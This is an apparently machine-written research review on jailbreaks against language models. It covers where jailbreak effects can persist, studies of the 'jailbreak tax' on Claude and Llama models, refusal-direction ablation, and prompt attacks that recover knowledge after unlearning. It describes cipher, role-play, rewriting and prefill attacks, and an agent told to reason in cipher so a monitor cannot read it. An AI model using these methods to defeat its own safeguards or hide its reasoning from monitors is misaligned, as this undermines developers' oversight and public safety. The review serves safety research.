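# Persistence of jailbreak effects and reactivation of suppressed abilities in language models

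## Jailbreaks, suppressed abilities and the places an effect can be stored

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes jailbreaks among the attacks that a system's own user carries out by prompting. Researchers have made three claims about what follows from a successful jailbreak: that it brings back abilities that training had suppressed, that it can create something like a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off), and that its effects carry over into later answers, sessions or models. Whether any of this is possible depends on where in the system an effect could be stored once the answer is finished.

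### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, the numbers that training fixed, determine how it responds. Its context is all the text it reads before producing the next answer: the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and its own replies. From the weights and the context the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. In the notation of Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for making models forget, θ stands for the weights, x for the input and y for the answer. Written out token by token, the probability of an answer is

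$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer already on the page. Computing this changes nothing in θ. A chat program can make it look otherwise, because it supplies the earlier conversation along with each new message. A model that refers at turn ten to something from turn one has the text of turn one in front of it.

A jailbreak prompt leaves a model's stored weights unchanged, although its effect can be described as a change in weights. Models learn from examples in a prompt, and *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that running a transformer block (the repeating unit of these models) with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly altered weights. In a sense, then, a jailbreak prompt acts like a small piece of training. But the altered weights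 are only a way of describing the computation. They are never saved, and without the context the equivalence yields the original weights.

Some experimental models are exceptions. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) compares frozen models with versions that update some of their weights while reading a document, so that they can later answer from those weights with only the end of the document in view. A prompt to such a model could have an effect that is stored in the weights, outside the context. A prompt to an ordinary chat model can't, so if two answers to the same question differ, either the context differed, someone changed the weights in between, or the random sampling of tokens differed.

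### Four places where an effect can last

The random draw stores nothing, so an effect that outlasts its answer must reach a later answer through the context or the weights. The context includes text from the current conversation and, in many products, notes that the assistant keeps between sessions. The weights change through further training, which needs data. An effect can therefore be stored in four places: the conversation, saved memory, training data and the weights.

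The conversation is the easiest place to clear. Opening a new chat removes the jailbreak prompt and the harmful reply from the context, which also ends any effect that depended on them, unless something copied them elsewhere.

Saved memory is the obvious place for such a copy. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can store details that a user asks it to remember or that it selects as useful, and it keeps them separately from the chat history. Deleting a chat does not automatically delete the memory. To remove the information, a user must delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any other source that holds it, such as a file or a connected app. Temporary chats create no memories, but they can read existing ones unless the user chooses the unpersonalised option before starting. Experiments run through the consumer product may therefore be affected by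 earlier chats, even when they start in a new one.

A transcript in a training set does not affect a model's answers until someone trains the model on it. The transcript may come from a provider's own customers. OpenAI, for example, may train on chats from personal accounts when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, but by default it does not train on chats from its business and education workspaces. The transcript may also come from the open web, since developers scrape a wide range of public sources. Deleting it from the training set before the training run prevents it from affecting the model.

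An effect produced by training is stored in the weights, so starting a new chat or clearing the memory doesn't remove it. The developer can restore a copy of the model from before that training or retrain without the offending data. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "exact unlearning" for retraining from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees.

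A prompt jailbreak directly changes only the conversation. It can affect saved memory if the product stores something from the exchange, and it can affect the weights only if the text is later used for training. An attacker with access to the weights can instead fine-tune the refusals away, but that is a different attack, and its effect persists because it changes the weights directly.

### Suppressed, removed and hidden

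In pre-training, a chat model learns general patterns from vast amounts of text and acquires some abilities its developers don't want it to have. They then train it further on examples of good replies and on human preferences between replies. This later stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Refusal training changes the model's answers, but evidence from jailbroken models suggests that much of the underlying ability remains.

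A suppressed ability is one that a model still has but, because of training, does not use when asked normally. Reactivation is the return of that ability after a prompt, further training or some other intervention. A removed ability is one that the weights no longer support at all. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate category, in which the internal traces are weaker but still present, and reserves "true forgetting" for a model whose behavior and internal representations are as if it had never seen the data.

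Unlearning is training that aims at removal. Ren and colleagues define its target by comparison. Let $p^*$ be the output distribution of a model retrained without the data in question. Unlearning looks for a distribution $p_u$, among those a given method can reach, that lies as close to it as possible:

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

Here D is some measure of distance between distributions. The definition concerns outputs, so two models can agree on every question a tester thinks of and still differ internally. Methods designed to remove knowledge often hide it instead. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that prompts alone recover some of this knowledge, depending on the method.

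A backdoor is a behaviour stored in the weights that appears only when a specific trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues add that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would set it off by accident. Somebody plants a backdoor during training, whereas a jailbreak exploits a finished model without changing it. Because a prompt does not alter the weights, as explained above, it cannot plant a backdoor in this strict sense. At most it can set up a rule in the context that behaves like a backdoor for as long as the context lasts.

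Emergent misalignment, another common term in this literature, is broad misbehaviour on unrelated questions after a model has been given harmful examples from a narrow domain.

### What each claim has to be compared with

If a jailbroken model gives a correct answer that it withheld before, calling this reactivation assumes that the model already had the knowledge. It might have guessed, or the attack might have supplied the answer. The second possibility is plausible for attacks that optimise the model's numerical input directly, without the restriction to real words. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such attacks extract the "forgotten" text equally well from models that had unlearned it, models that still had it and base models. A single optimised token could make a model output 150 random characters, which no model had memorised.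 To support a claim of reactivation, researchers therefore need to run the same procedure on a model that never had the knowledge.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built a small version of this control. He invented 156 people and assigned each a birth city from a list of twelve. One model learned the facts for 108 of them. Another went through the same training with 48 of those 108 people left out. In further models, he trained away the answers for these 48 while freezing the lower layers, which guarantees that whatever those layers held about the facts is still there. He then scored how well different tests separated the suppressed models from the never-taught one, where 0.5 means no separation and values near 0 or 1 mean clear separation. The models' answers scored between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than chance. Tests that examined the internal layers or measured how fast a model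 relearned the facts scored between 0.65 and 1.00.

That is a strong reason not to conclude that a fact has been removed just because a model fails to state it, though the models were tiny by current standards (124 million and about 600 million parameters) and each fact was a single token. The internal tests also disagreed with one another when Kaleem applied them to real unlearning methods. In the smaller model, the suppressed versions gave the correct city average log-probabilities of −46 and −28, compared with −9 for the model that had never been taught about these people. Comparison with the never-taught model thus showed that suppression had made the right answer far less likely than ignorance would explain. Outsiders cannot build such a control for a large commercial model because they would have to train the whole model again, so most claims of reactivation have to rely on weaker evidence.

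A claim of backdoor-like behaviour requires testing the same request with and without the suspected trigger phrase. If the model misbehaves about as often without the phrase, the phrase is not a trigger. Testing other odd phrases also helps, because a model disrupted by any strange text is fragile rather than backdoored.

A test for carry-over compares the model's answer to a follow-up question with its answer to the same question in a fresh conversation, with saved memory off. If saved memory is suspected of carrying the effect, the comparison is with a session that lacks the stored note. If training data is suspected, it is with a model that had the same training without the harmful text.

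### Counting successes

Most of the experiments report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a human or automatic judge counts as answered. The name is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate counts requests, not attacks, so a request may count as a full success even if only one attack out of fifty worked on it.

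In a hypothetical experiment, researchers jailbreak a model and then make one further harmful request in the same conversation. They do this with 100 different requests, and the model answers 30. When they make the same 100 requests in fresh conversations, it answers 22. The success rate after a jailbreak is 30%, but only 8 percentage points of that can be attributed to carry-over, because the model answers 22% of the requests without a jailbreak. Even the 8-point difference is uncertain. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, its 95% interval runs from about −4 to +20 points, and it would take around 230 requests in each condition for the interval around a gap of this size to exclude zero.

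Now let the researchers try each request several times and count it as answered if any try succeeds. If every try has the same chance p, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, illustrate the formula with a request that succeeds 1% of the time: over 90 tries the figure becomes about 60%. With the invented rates of 30% and 22% per try, it gives:

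| Tries after the jailbreak | Tries in a fresh conversation | Success after the jailbreak | Success when fresh | Apparent carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| 3 | 1 | 65.7% | 22% | 43.7 points |
| 3 | 3 | 65.7% | 52.5% | 13.2 points |
| 10 | 10 | 97.2% | 91.7% | 5.5 points |

The second row is the one to worry about. Three tries on one side against one on the other turn 8 points into almost 44, and would show some 30 points even if the jailbreak had no lasting effect whatever. Equal numbers of tries remove that error, but the gap still grows and then shrinks as both rates approach 100%, so a carry-over figure means little without the number of tries behind it. (The formula also assumes that all requests are equally hard. If 22 of them always succeeded and the other 78 never did, repetition would change nothing. Real lists fall somewhere in between.)

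Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a model to answer it. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. None succeeded in their main benchmark, but when they sampled 100 answers to each, their stricter automatic judge counted half of the requests as answered. Chouldechova and colleagues got a success rate of 83% on the same model with 50 samples per request at a very high randomness setting. That is close to the 88% that an earlier study reported for its best jailbreak, although the judges were not identical and many of the "harmful" requests in that set were fairly innocent. Trying several settings of an attack has a similar effect. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found gaps of 18 to 33 percentage points between the success rate of an attack's best single setting and the share of requests that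 succeeded under at least one setting.

The judge can also create a false difference. In the benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that translate requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge counted any reply without refusal phrases as a success, and 2.7% of the time when it counted only useful replies. Many of the replies had just translated the request back into English. Using the same judge throughout does not fully solve this, because its errors may affect the two conditions differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both actually fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. That 14-point gap is larger than the 8-point gap in the invented experiment. Replies in a jailbroken conversation often differ in tone and format from replies in a fresh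 one, so a carry-over study needs to check its judge against human judgments of replies from both.

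## Safety-trained models: what abilities a jailbreak brings back

Refusal training leaves much of a model's underlying ability in place, but a jailbroken model often answers less well than the same model would if it had never learned to refuse. Researchers call this loss in accuracy or answer quality the jailbreak tax. A tax of 0% means the whole ability is available again, while a tax near 100% means the model no longer refuses but its answers are worthless.

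### Claude models under 28 jailbreaks

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the jailbreak tax, the loss of performance a jailbreak causes, on recent commercial models. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they tested. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from outside experts who had been trying to break the company's safeguards. Nineteen encode the question with a cipher, and the other nine use techniques such as role-play, injected instructions or strings of characters found by optimisation. Each jailbreak is a fixed template, with an encoding step for the ciphers, so no second language model has to reword the question.

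They tested the jailbreaks on five models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology and laboratory work. They also ran Opus 4.6 with its "thinking" setting at maximum, which lets the model write out long reasoning before it answers. They combined each jailbreak with ten prompting strategies and kept the best score, because a real attacker would try several ways of asking. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the baseline without a jailbreak the same ten tries.

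For a jailbreak j, a benchmark b and a model m, the relative degradation is

$$\mathrm{RelDeg}(j,b,m) = 1 - \frac{\max_{s}\,\mathrm{Acc}(j,b,m,s)}{\max_{s}\,\mathrm{Acc}_0(b,m,s)}$$

where s runs over the ten strategies, Acc is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly under the jailbreak, and Acc₀ is the same share without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku 4.5 scored 64.6% without a jailbreak and 39.1% on average with one. It lost 25.5 points, or 39.5% of its baseline accuracy.

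The table gives accuracy in per cent without a jailbreak and, after the arrow, the average over all 28. WMDP Bio tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and CloningScenarios asks about multi-step DNA cloning work. The last column averages the relative loss over all five tests. (Zhu and colleagues report its first and last figures; the four in between follow from their accuracy data.)

| Model | WMDP Bio | GPQA Diamond | CloningScenarios | Average loss |
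|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2 → 55.1 | 64.6 → 39.1 | 57.6 → 39.7 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 63.6 → 44.7 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 89.9 → 87.8 | 92.4 → 87.3 | 97.0 → 73.2 | 7.7% |

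The trend is probably steeper than it appears in the last column. A model guessing at random would still get about 25% of WMDP questions right, because each has four options. Counting only accuracy above 25%, Haiku 4.5 lost 47% of its accuracy on WMDP Bio rather than 33%, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 3% rather than 2%.

Most of the 7.7% average loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking comes from one test, CloningScenarios. Without it, the average loss would be about 3.5%. On that test, thinking raised the baseline score by 21 points but the jailbroken score by only about 10. The test probably has only 33 questions, since every baseline score on it is a multiple of 1/33, so a single answer would change the score by about three points.

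Ciphers explain much of the difference between models. In transcripts from three of the models, decoding the question successfully correlated strongly with answering it correctly (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced performance only slightly from Sonnet 4 upwards. Jailbreaks that add more tokens to the prompt also tend to reduce performance more, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

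Jailbreaks lowered scores more on tests that need reasoning than on tests of recall. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning a test needs by comparing the model's baseline score when it answers at once with its score under the best strategy that lets it reason first. The gap was about 1 point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, the jailbreak loss was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. For the stronger models, ranking the five tests by reasoning gap gave nearly the same order as ranking them by jailbreak loss. The researchers call this pattern suggestive, and the comparison covers only five tests, which also differ in other ways.

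Jailbreaks caused much larger performance losses in a preliminary test with an agent. The agent, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, had to complete 30 open-ended biology tasks by searching the web, calling other tools and delegating work to copies of itself. Its baseline score was 58.6%, and nine jailbreaks reduced it by 40% on average, with individual losses between 1.7% and 75.6%. The same model lost 8–15% on the single-question tests. The agent's losses were larger partly because the researchers told it to keep working in cipher throughout. Without that instruction, it decoded the task once and continued in plain text, which a monitor could easily read. The agent only partly complied. The 40% therefore includes the loss from reasoning in cipher, and a more skilful attacker might lose less.

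Anthropic tested only its own models. The result is unflattering to the company, and Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on the jailbreak tax (the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken) as a safety margin, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly because the full templates are unpublished. The study measured accuracy separately from whether an attack gets past Anthropic's safety filters. Most of the 28 attacks do not, but the one that did so most reliably reduced accuracy very little.

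The harmless questions are a bigger limitation. They stand in for requests about biological weapons because they have known answers and are safe to publish. But Claude models answer them without a jailbreak, as the baseline scores show, so the experiment measures how much the disguise interferes with answering. It doesn't show that a jailbroken model performs well on requests it would otherwise refuse.

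### An earlier study with artificial refusals

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) found losses of up to about 90%, and the losses were no smaller in more capable models. Their experiment did involve refusals, but they created these themselves.

They did this because a jailbreak tax needs a baseline, and for truly harmful requests the baseline is missing. Outsiders rarely have access to a version of a commercial model from before its refusal training, and judging whether, say, weapons instructions are correct takes an expert. Nikolić and colleagues instead took open Llama 3.1 models, measured their accuracy on mathematics and biology questions with known answers, and then made the models refuse those subjects. For some models they used a standing instruction, for others fine-tuning on examples of refusals. The fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model refused 95.5% of GSM8K,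 a set of grade-school word problems that it had previously solved 93.9% of the time. The researchers then attacked the refusals and compared accuracy with the original score:

$$\mathrm{JTax} = \frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil} - \mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy. JailUtil is the accuracy on only the questions that the jailbreak got the model to answer, so an attack doesn't look more damaging just because it gets few answers.

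The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. Using a second language model to rewrite the prompt until the target complied cut the 70-billion model's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 91%, leaving about 8 correct answers in 100. Filling the prompt with many examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly, although the attack succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Countermanding the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, and undoing the refusals by further training largely preserved it. These last two results serve as controls showing that making the model refuse had not damaged its mathematical ability, so the losses under other attacks must come from the attacks.

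Because artificial refusals may be shallower than real safety training, Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with its existing safety training. They rewrote the maths problems to involve bombs, drugs and similar subjects, and the model refused 92.8% of them. For the baseline, they rewrote the problems with unicorns and magic potions, in case strange vocabulary alone made them harder. Two rewriting attacks then got answers more than 99% of the time. The largest loss of accuracy under any attack was 26%.

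### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the 91% is the worst result for one attack on one test, whereas 33.1% and 7.7% are averages over 28 jailbreaks and five tests. The averages also hide bad cases, such as one of the harder ciphers, which lowered the accuracy of Sonnet 4.5 and the two Opus models by roughly a third.

The answer format also limits how large a loss can be. GSM8K requires a numerical answer, so a jailbroken model's score can fall to nearly zero. On a four-option test, random guessing still scores about 25%. A model that starts at 79.2%, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama did on the biology questions, would then show a jailbreak tax of only 68%. All five tests in the Anthropic study were multiple-choice. The format cannot explain the whole difference, though, because even Haiku 4.5's average loss was well short of what guessing would produce.

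The difference between the two studies' results probably comes mostly from the attacks they used. The largest losses in accuracy on GSM8K came from the two methods in which another model rewrites the prompt, and the Anthropic study has no attack of that kind. A rewritten maths problem may lose a quantity or gain a misleading one, causing the target model to fail a question it would otherwise have solved. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the rewriting model not to change the question, but they still found large losses. Fixed templates carry less of this risk. The studies' results are closer where they tested broadly similar attacks, and both found some that barely reduced performance.

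The choice of prompting strategy has an effect in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues kept the best result from ten strategies, including one that tells the model to decode the whole question before reasoning about it. With a single fixed strategy, they would have underestimated the retained accuracy by several points on most jailbreaks. This difference is far too small to explain a gap of 50 points or more.

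Zhu and colleagues counted every question, so a refusal or a failure to decode lowered the score, while Nikolić and colleagues left out questions on which the jailbreak failed. This difference should have made the Anthropic losses look worse, but the losses were still lower in the newer study.

The two studies' evidence on whether capability helps comes from models that barely overlap in capability. The Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 69.5%, 79.2% and 82.8% on WMDP's biology questions before any refusal training. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the Anthropic study, scored 82.2% on the same benchmark, though the comparison is rough because the question sets and prompts were not identical. The tax quite possibly stays flat up to about that level and falls above it, particularly for ciphers, which a model has to be able to read before it can answer.

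Settling this would require running the rewriting attacks on newer models, or Anthropic's templates on the Llama models. The closest existing test is the Claude 3.5 Haiku result, which included rewriting attacks and found no loss above 26%. This suggests that the model matters even for these attacks, but the questions and the kind of refusal also changed. For now, the loss measured for one combination of attack, model and task is a poor guide to the loss for another.

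### What a jailbreak changes inside the model

As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded these activations in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, at the positions between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer. For a given layer and position they averaged the activations over harmful instructions (μ) and over harmless ones (ν) and took the difference:

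$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu} - \boldsymbol{\nu}$$

The vector r is a direction in the space of possible activations. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that lay along r, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

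Removing the refusal direction had very little effect on the models' abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before, and 90.8% on GSM8K, compared with 91.2%. Scores on a truthfulness test fell slightly but consistently across models, possibly because some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse. So refusal can be turned off without losing much accuracy. When a prompt jailbreak lowers accuracy a lot, the likely cause is the method it uses to avoid refusal, such as a cipher or rewriting.

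Researchers with access to a model's weights can permanently remove the refusal direction by editing them. A jailbreak prompt can suppress the same direction without changing the weights. Arditi and colleagues gave a small model 128 harmful requests, with and without a string of characters known to defeat refusal. The string reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. They tested only one such string, on one model.

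*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct directions for them rather than a single one. Steering along any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The kinds of refusal seem to share a common core, with other features shaping their style.

Different jailbreaks may also share a mechanism. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) built a "jailbreak vector" for each of several attack types by averaging the difference in activations between the same requests with and without the jailbreak. They then subtracted one type's vector while the model read jailbreaks of other types that had succeeded. In four older open models that are easy to jailbreak, the success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending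 on the vector. Subtracting a random vector of equal size, to control for the effect of merely disturbing the model, left the rate between 57% and 71%. Even a vector built from meaningless character strings worked against role-play and other readable attacks.

Ball and colleagues looked for the shared element in the model's representation of harmfulness. They removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the test. In Vicuna 13B, one of the four models, the average success rate after steering rose from 2% to 48%, so suppression of the harmfulness signal explains a good part of the effect there. In MPT 7B, the rate rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%. The attacks that suppressed the signal most were also not the most successful.

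There is some dispute over whether jailbroken models stop detecting that a request is harmful, or detect it and answer anyway. *Minionese* (2026) and *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) both cite experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness signal in the instruction and a separate refusal signal just after it. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Ball and colleagues measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction, close to where refusal forms, and confirmed their harmfulness direction by showing that it induces refusal. That direction may therefore contain some of both signals.

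Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, doubt that one explanation covers every jailbreak. They compare a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbroken version that it answers. Their method copies small pieces of the refused prompt's activations, each representing one concept at one token, into the jailbroken prompt's activations until the model refuses again. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, this took six to eight changes on average, while earlier methods often still failed after 20.

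To counter one role-play jailbreak, it was enough to strengthen a concept that is normally active on harmful requests and weaken one associated with harmless programming questions. The jailbreak had apparently suppressed a refusal signal and made the request look like ordinary coding work. The concept labels are interpretations, and the researchers could not make sense of the last change in an earlier layer of the same example.

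Kumar and Ahuja mostly counted a refusal as restored when the first token of the answer matched the first token of the original refusal. They report cases where this goes wrong, but it is less crude than it sounds, because refusal training itself acts mainly on the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models they came from. They gave both versions the same harmful request x and the same harmful answer y, and measured at each position k how much their predictions for the next token differed:

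$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The safety-trained model differed greatly from the base model over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model therefore continues it much as the base model would. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model's share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. Conversely, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with an apology and the start of a refusal.

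This happens because people who write example answers for training don't normally begin a harmful reply and then change their minds, so the model sees few examples of stopping midway. Shallow training also helps to explain why repeating an unaltered request can succeed, as it did with Llama 2 in the repeated-sampling experiments. An unusual opening, sampled by chance, can be enough to take the answer past the point where refusal normally starts.

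Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Newer work suggests that standard methods still have the problem. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of the answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. A model's activations may still signal that an answer is harmful even when the model doesn't refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer reveals a clear signal of this kind, which grows stronger as the answer goes on.

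### Withheld knowledge and multiple-choice questions

Changing a question's format can be enough to make a model use knowledge that it otherwise withholds. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B WMDP questions both with four answer options and as open questions. They asked Llama each open question ten times. Llama almost always answered the multiple-choice version, even for questions it had refused in most of the open attempts, and it was correct on those about as often as on questions it had never refused.

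The activations fit this behaviour. In Llama, multiple-choice versions of the mostly refused questions had a cosine similarity of about 0.035 with the refusal direction, close to the 0.03 for harmless text, while the open versions reached 0.11 to 0.12. The instruction to answer with a letter caused most of the effect. When the researchers disabled the parts of the network that contribute most to choosing a letter, the probability of starting a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. This supports their explanation, but the increase is small, and the evidence from Qwen was weaker.

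This is good evidence of withheld knowledge, since the same model shows it in one format and refuses to give it in another. It also limits what the multiple-choice results in both tax studies can show. Choosing the right letter is easier than writing a correct procedure, and models can answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone. In the Anthropic study's two-stage strategies, the options were in plain text even when the question was in cipher. High accuracy under a jailbreak shows that the knowledge is still usable, but a score of 87.8% on WMDP Bio doesn't mean 87.8% of open-ended harmful requests would get a correct answer.

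In all of these experiments, the model had the ability before the jailbreak, so none of them tested whether a prompt can restore an ability that the weights no longer support. When developers have tried to remove knowledge by unlearning, researchers need a different experiment that first tests whether any of that knowledge remains.

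## Unlearned knowledge: recovery by prompts and by further training

Whether a prompt can bring back unlearned knowledge depends on how the developer tried to remove it. In the broadest comparison covered here, seven of eight unlearning methods withstood simple changes to the prompt. Further training recovers the knowledge much more reliably, but the result is harder to interpret, because training can also teach a model things it never knew.

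### Two ways to make a model forget

Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the training text becomes more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse. The developer collects a forget set, D_f, of text that the model should no longer know. The training software works out which small change to each weight would make that text more probable, and then makes the opposite change. Repeating this step minimises

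$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where y is the unwanted answer to the input x. As Ren and colleagues explain, this can badly damage the rest of the model, so developers usually add a loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ on text that the model should keep, with a constant λ to set the balance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_r$$

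Even then, log P has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing the probability down until the model writes nonsense. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows this by comparing the model with its original version. Its loss for a single example can be written as

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where P_ref is the original model's probability and β is a positive constant. As the unwanted answer becomes unlikely, the ratio and the loss both approach zero, and the pressure on the weights fades.

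Both losses depend only on how probable the unwanted text is, and training can make a text improbable in many ways without erasing the fact in it. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, use the example "The capital of France is Paris". Training could make "Paris" less likely by breaking the link between the country and the city, but also by damaging the model's general representation of capitals or its tendency to give an answer after "is". They compared the weight changes and found that unlearning this sentence also unlearned the corresponding fact about Madrid 84% as strongly, so much of the change had affected representations that the two facts share.

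Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with questions about invented writers that supports the same conclusion. The model had learned and then unlearned some of the questions, had learned and kept others, and had never seen the rest. After unlearning, its activations for the kept and never-seen questions were still close together, while those for the unlearned questions formed a separate group. If unlearning had returned the model to its earlier state, its activations for the unlearned questions should have resembled those for the never-seen ones. The model also did worse on an ordinary question when an unlearned one was placed beside it. It had apparently learned to recognise the unwanted material and to answer badly when it appeared.

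A second family of methods disrupts the model's internal representations. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) picks a layer l and a random direction u. It then retrains a few layers so that text from the forget set produces activations h along u, while text worth keeping produces almost the same activations as before:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\|h_\theta^{(l)}(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big\|h_\theta^{(l)}(x_r) - h_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(l)}(x_r)\big\|^2$$

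Here x_f is text to forget, x_r is text to keep, c sets the size of the random target and α weights the second term. Later layers receive noise instead of a usable representation of the topic, so the model answers badly. But the loss has no term for the stored facts themselves. The layers outside the retrained block keep their old weights, so anything that restores usable activations could make them work again. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression for this reason. They class gradient ascent as attempted removal that often ends in suppression too.

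### Eight methods under altered prompts

Researchers usually test unlearning methods on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose biology questions also featured in the jailbreak experiments. The biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions and the cybersecurity part has 1,987. Guessing gives a score of about 25%, though random variation could put the biology score between about 22.6% and 27.4%. A successful method should lower the score to roughly that range and leave scores on general tests unchanged. A score a few points above 25% doesn't necessarily mean that hazardous knowledge remains, because a model can sometimes rule out an option by general reasoning.

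*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* reports WMDP results for eight unlearning methods on Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 models from 2023 or 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers asked the models each question in many forms. They gave five worked examples first, rewrote the question as a conversation or a poem, removed its technical terms or replaced them with variables, and translated it into other languages. They also put meaningless filler text in English, Latin or Hindi before the unchanged question.

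Hindi filler placed before the question was unusually effective against one unlearning method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). The original Zephyr model answered 66.5% of the biology questions correctly, and the ELM version answered about 30%. With the filler, the ELM version reached 57.3%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filler restored the model to nearly four-fifths of its original advantage over chance.

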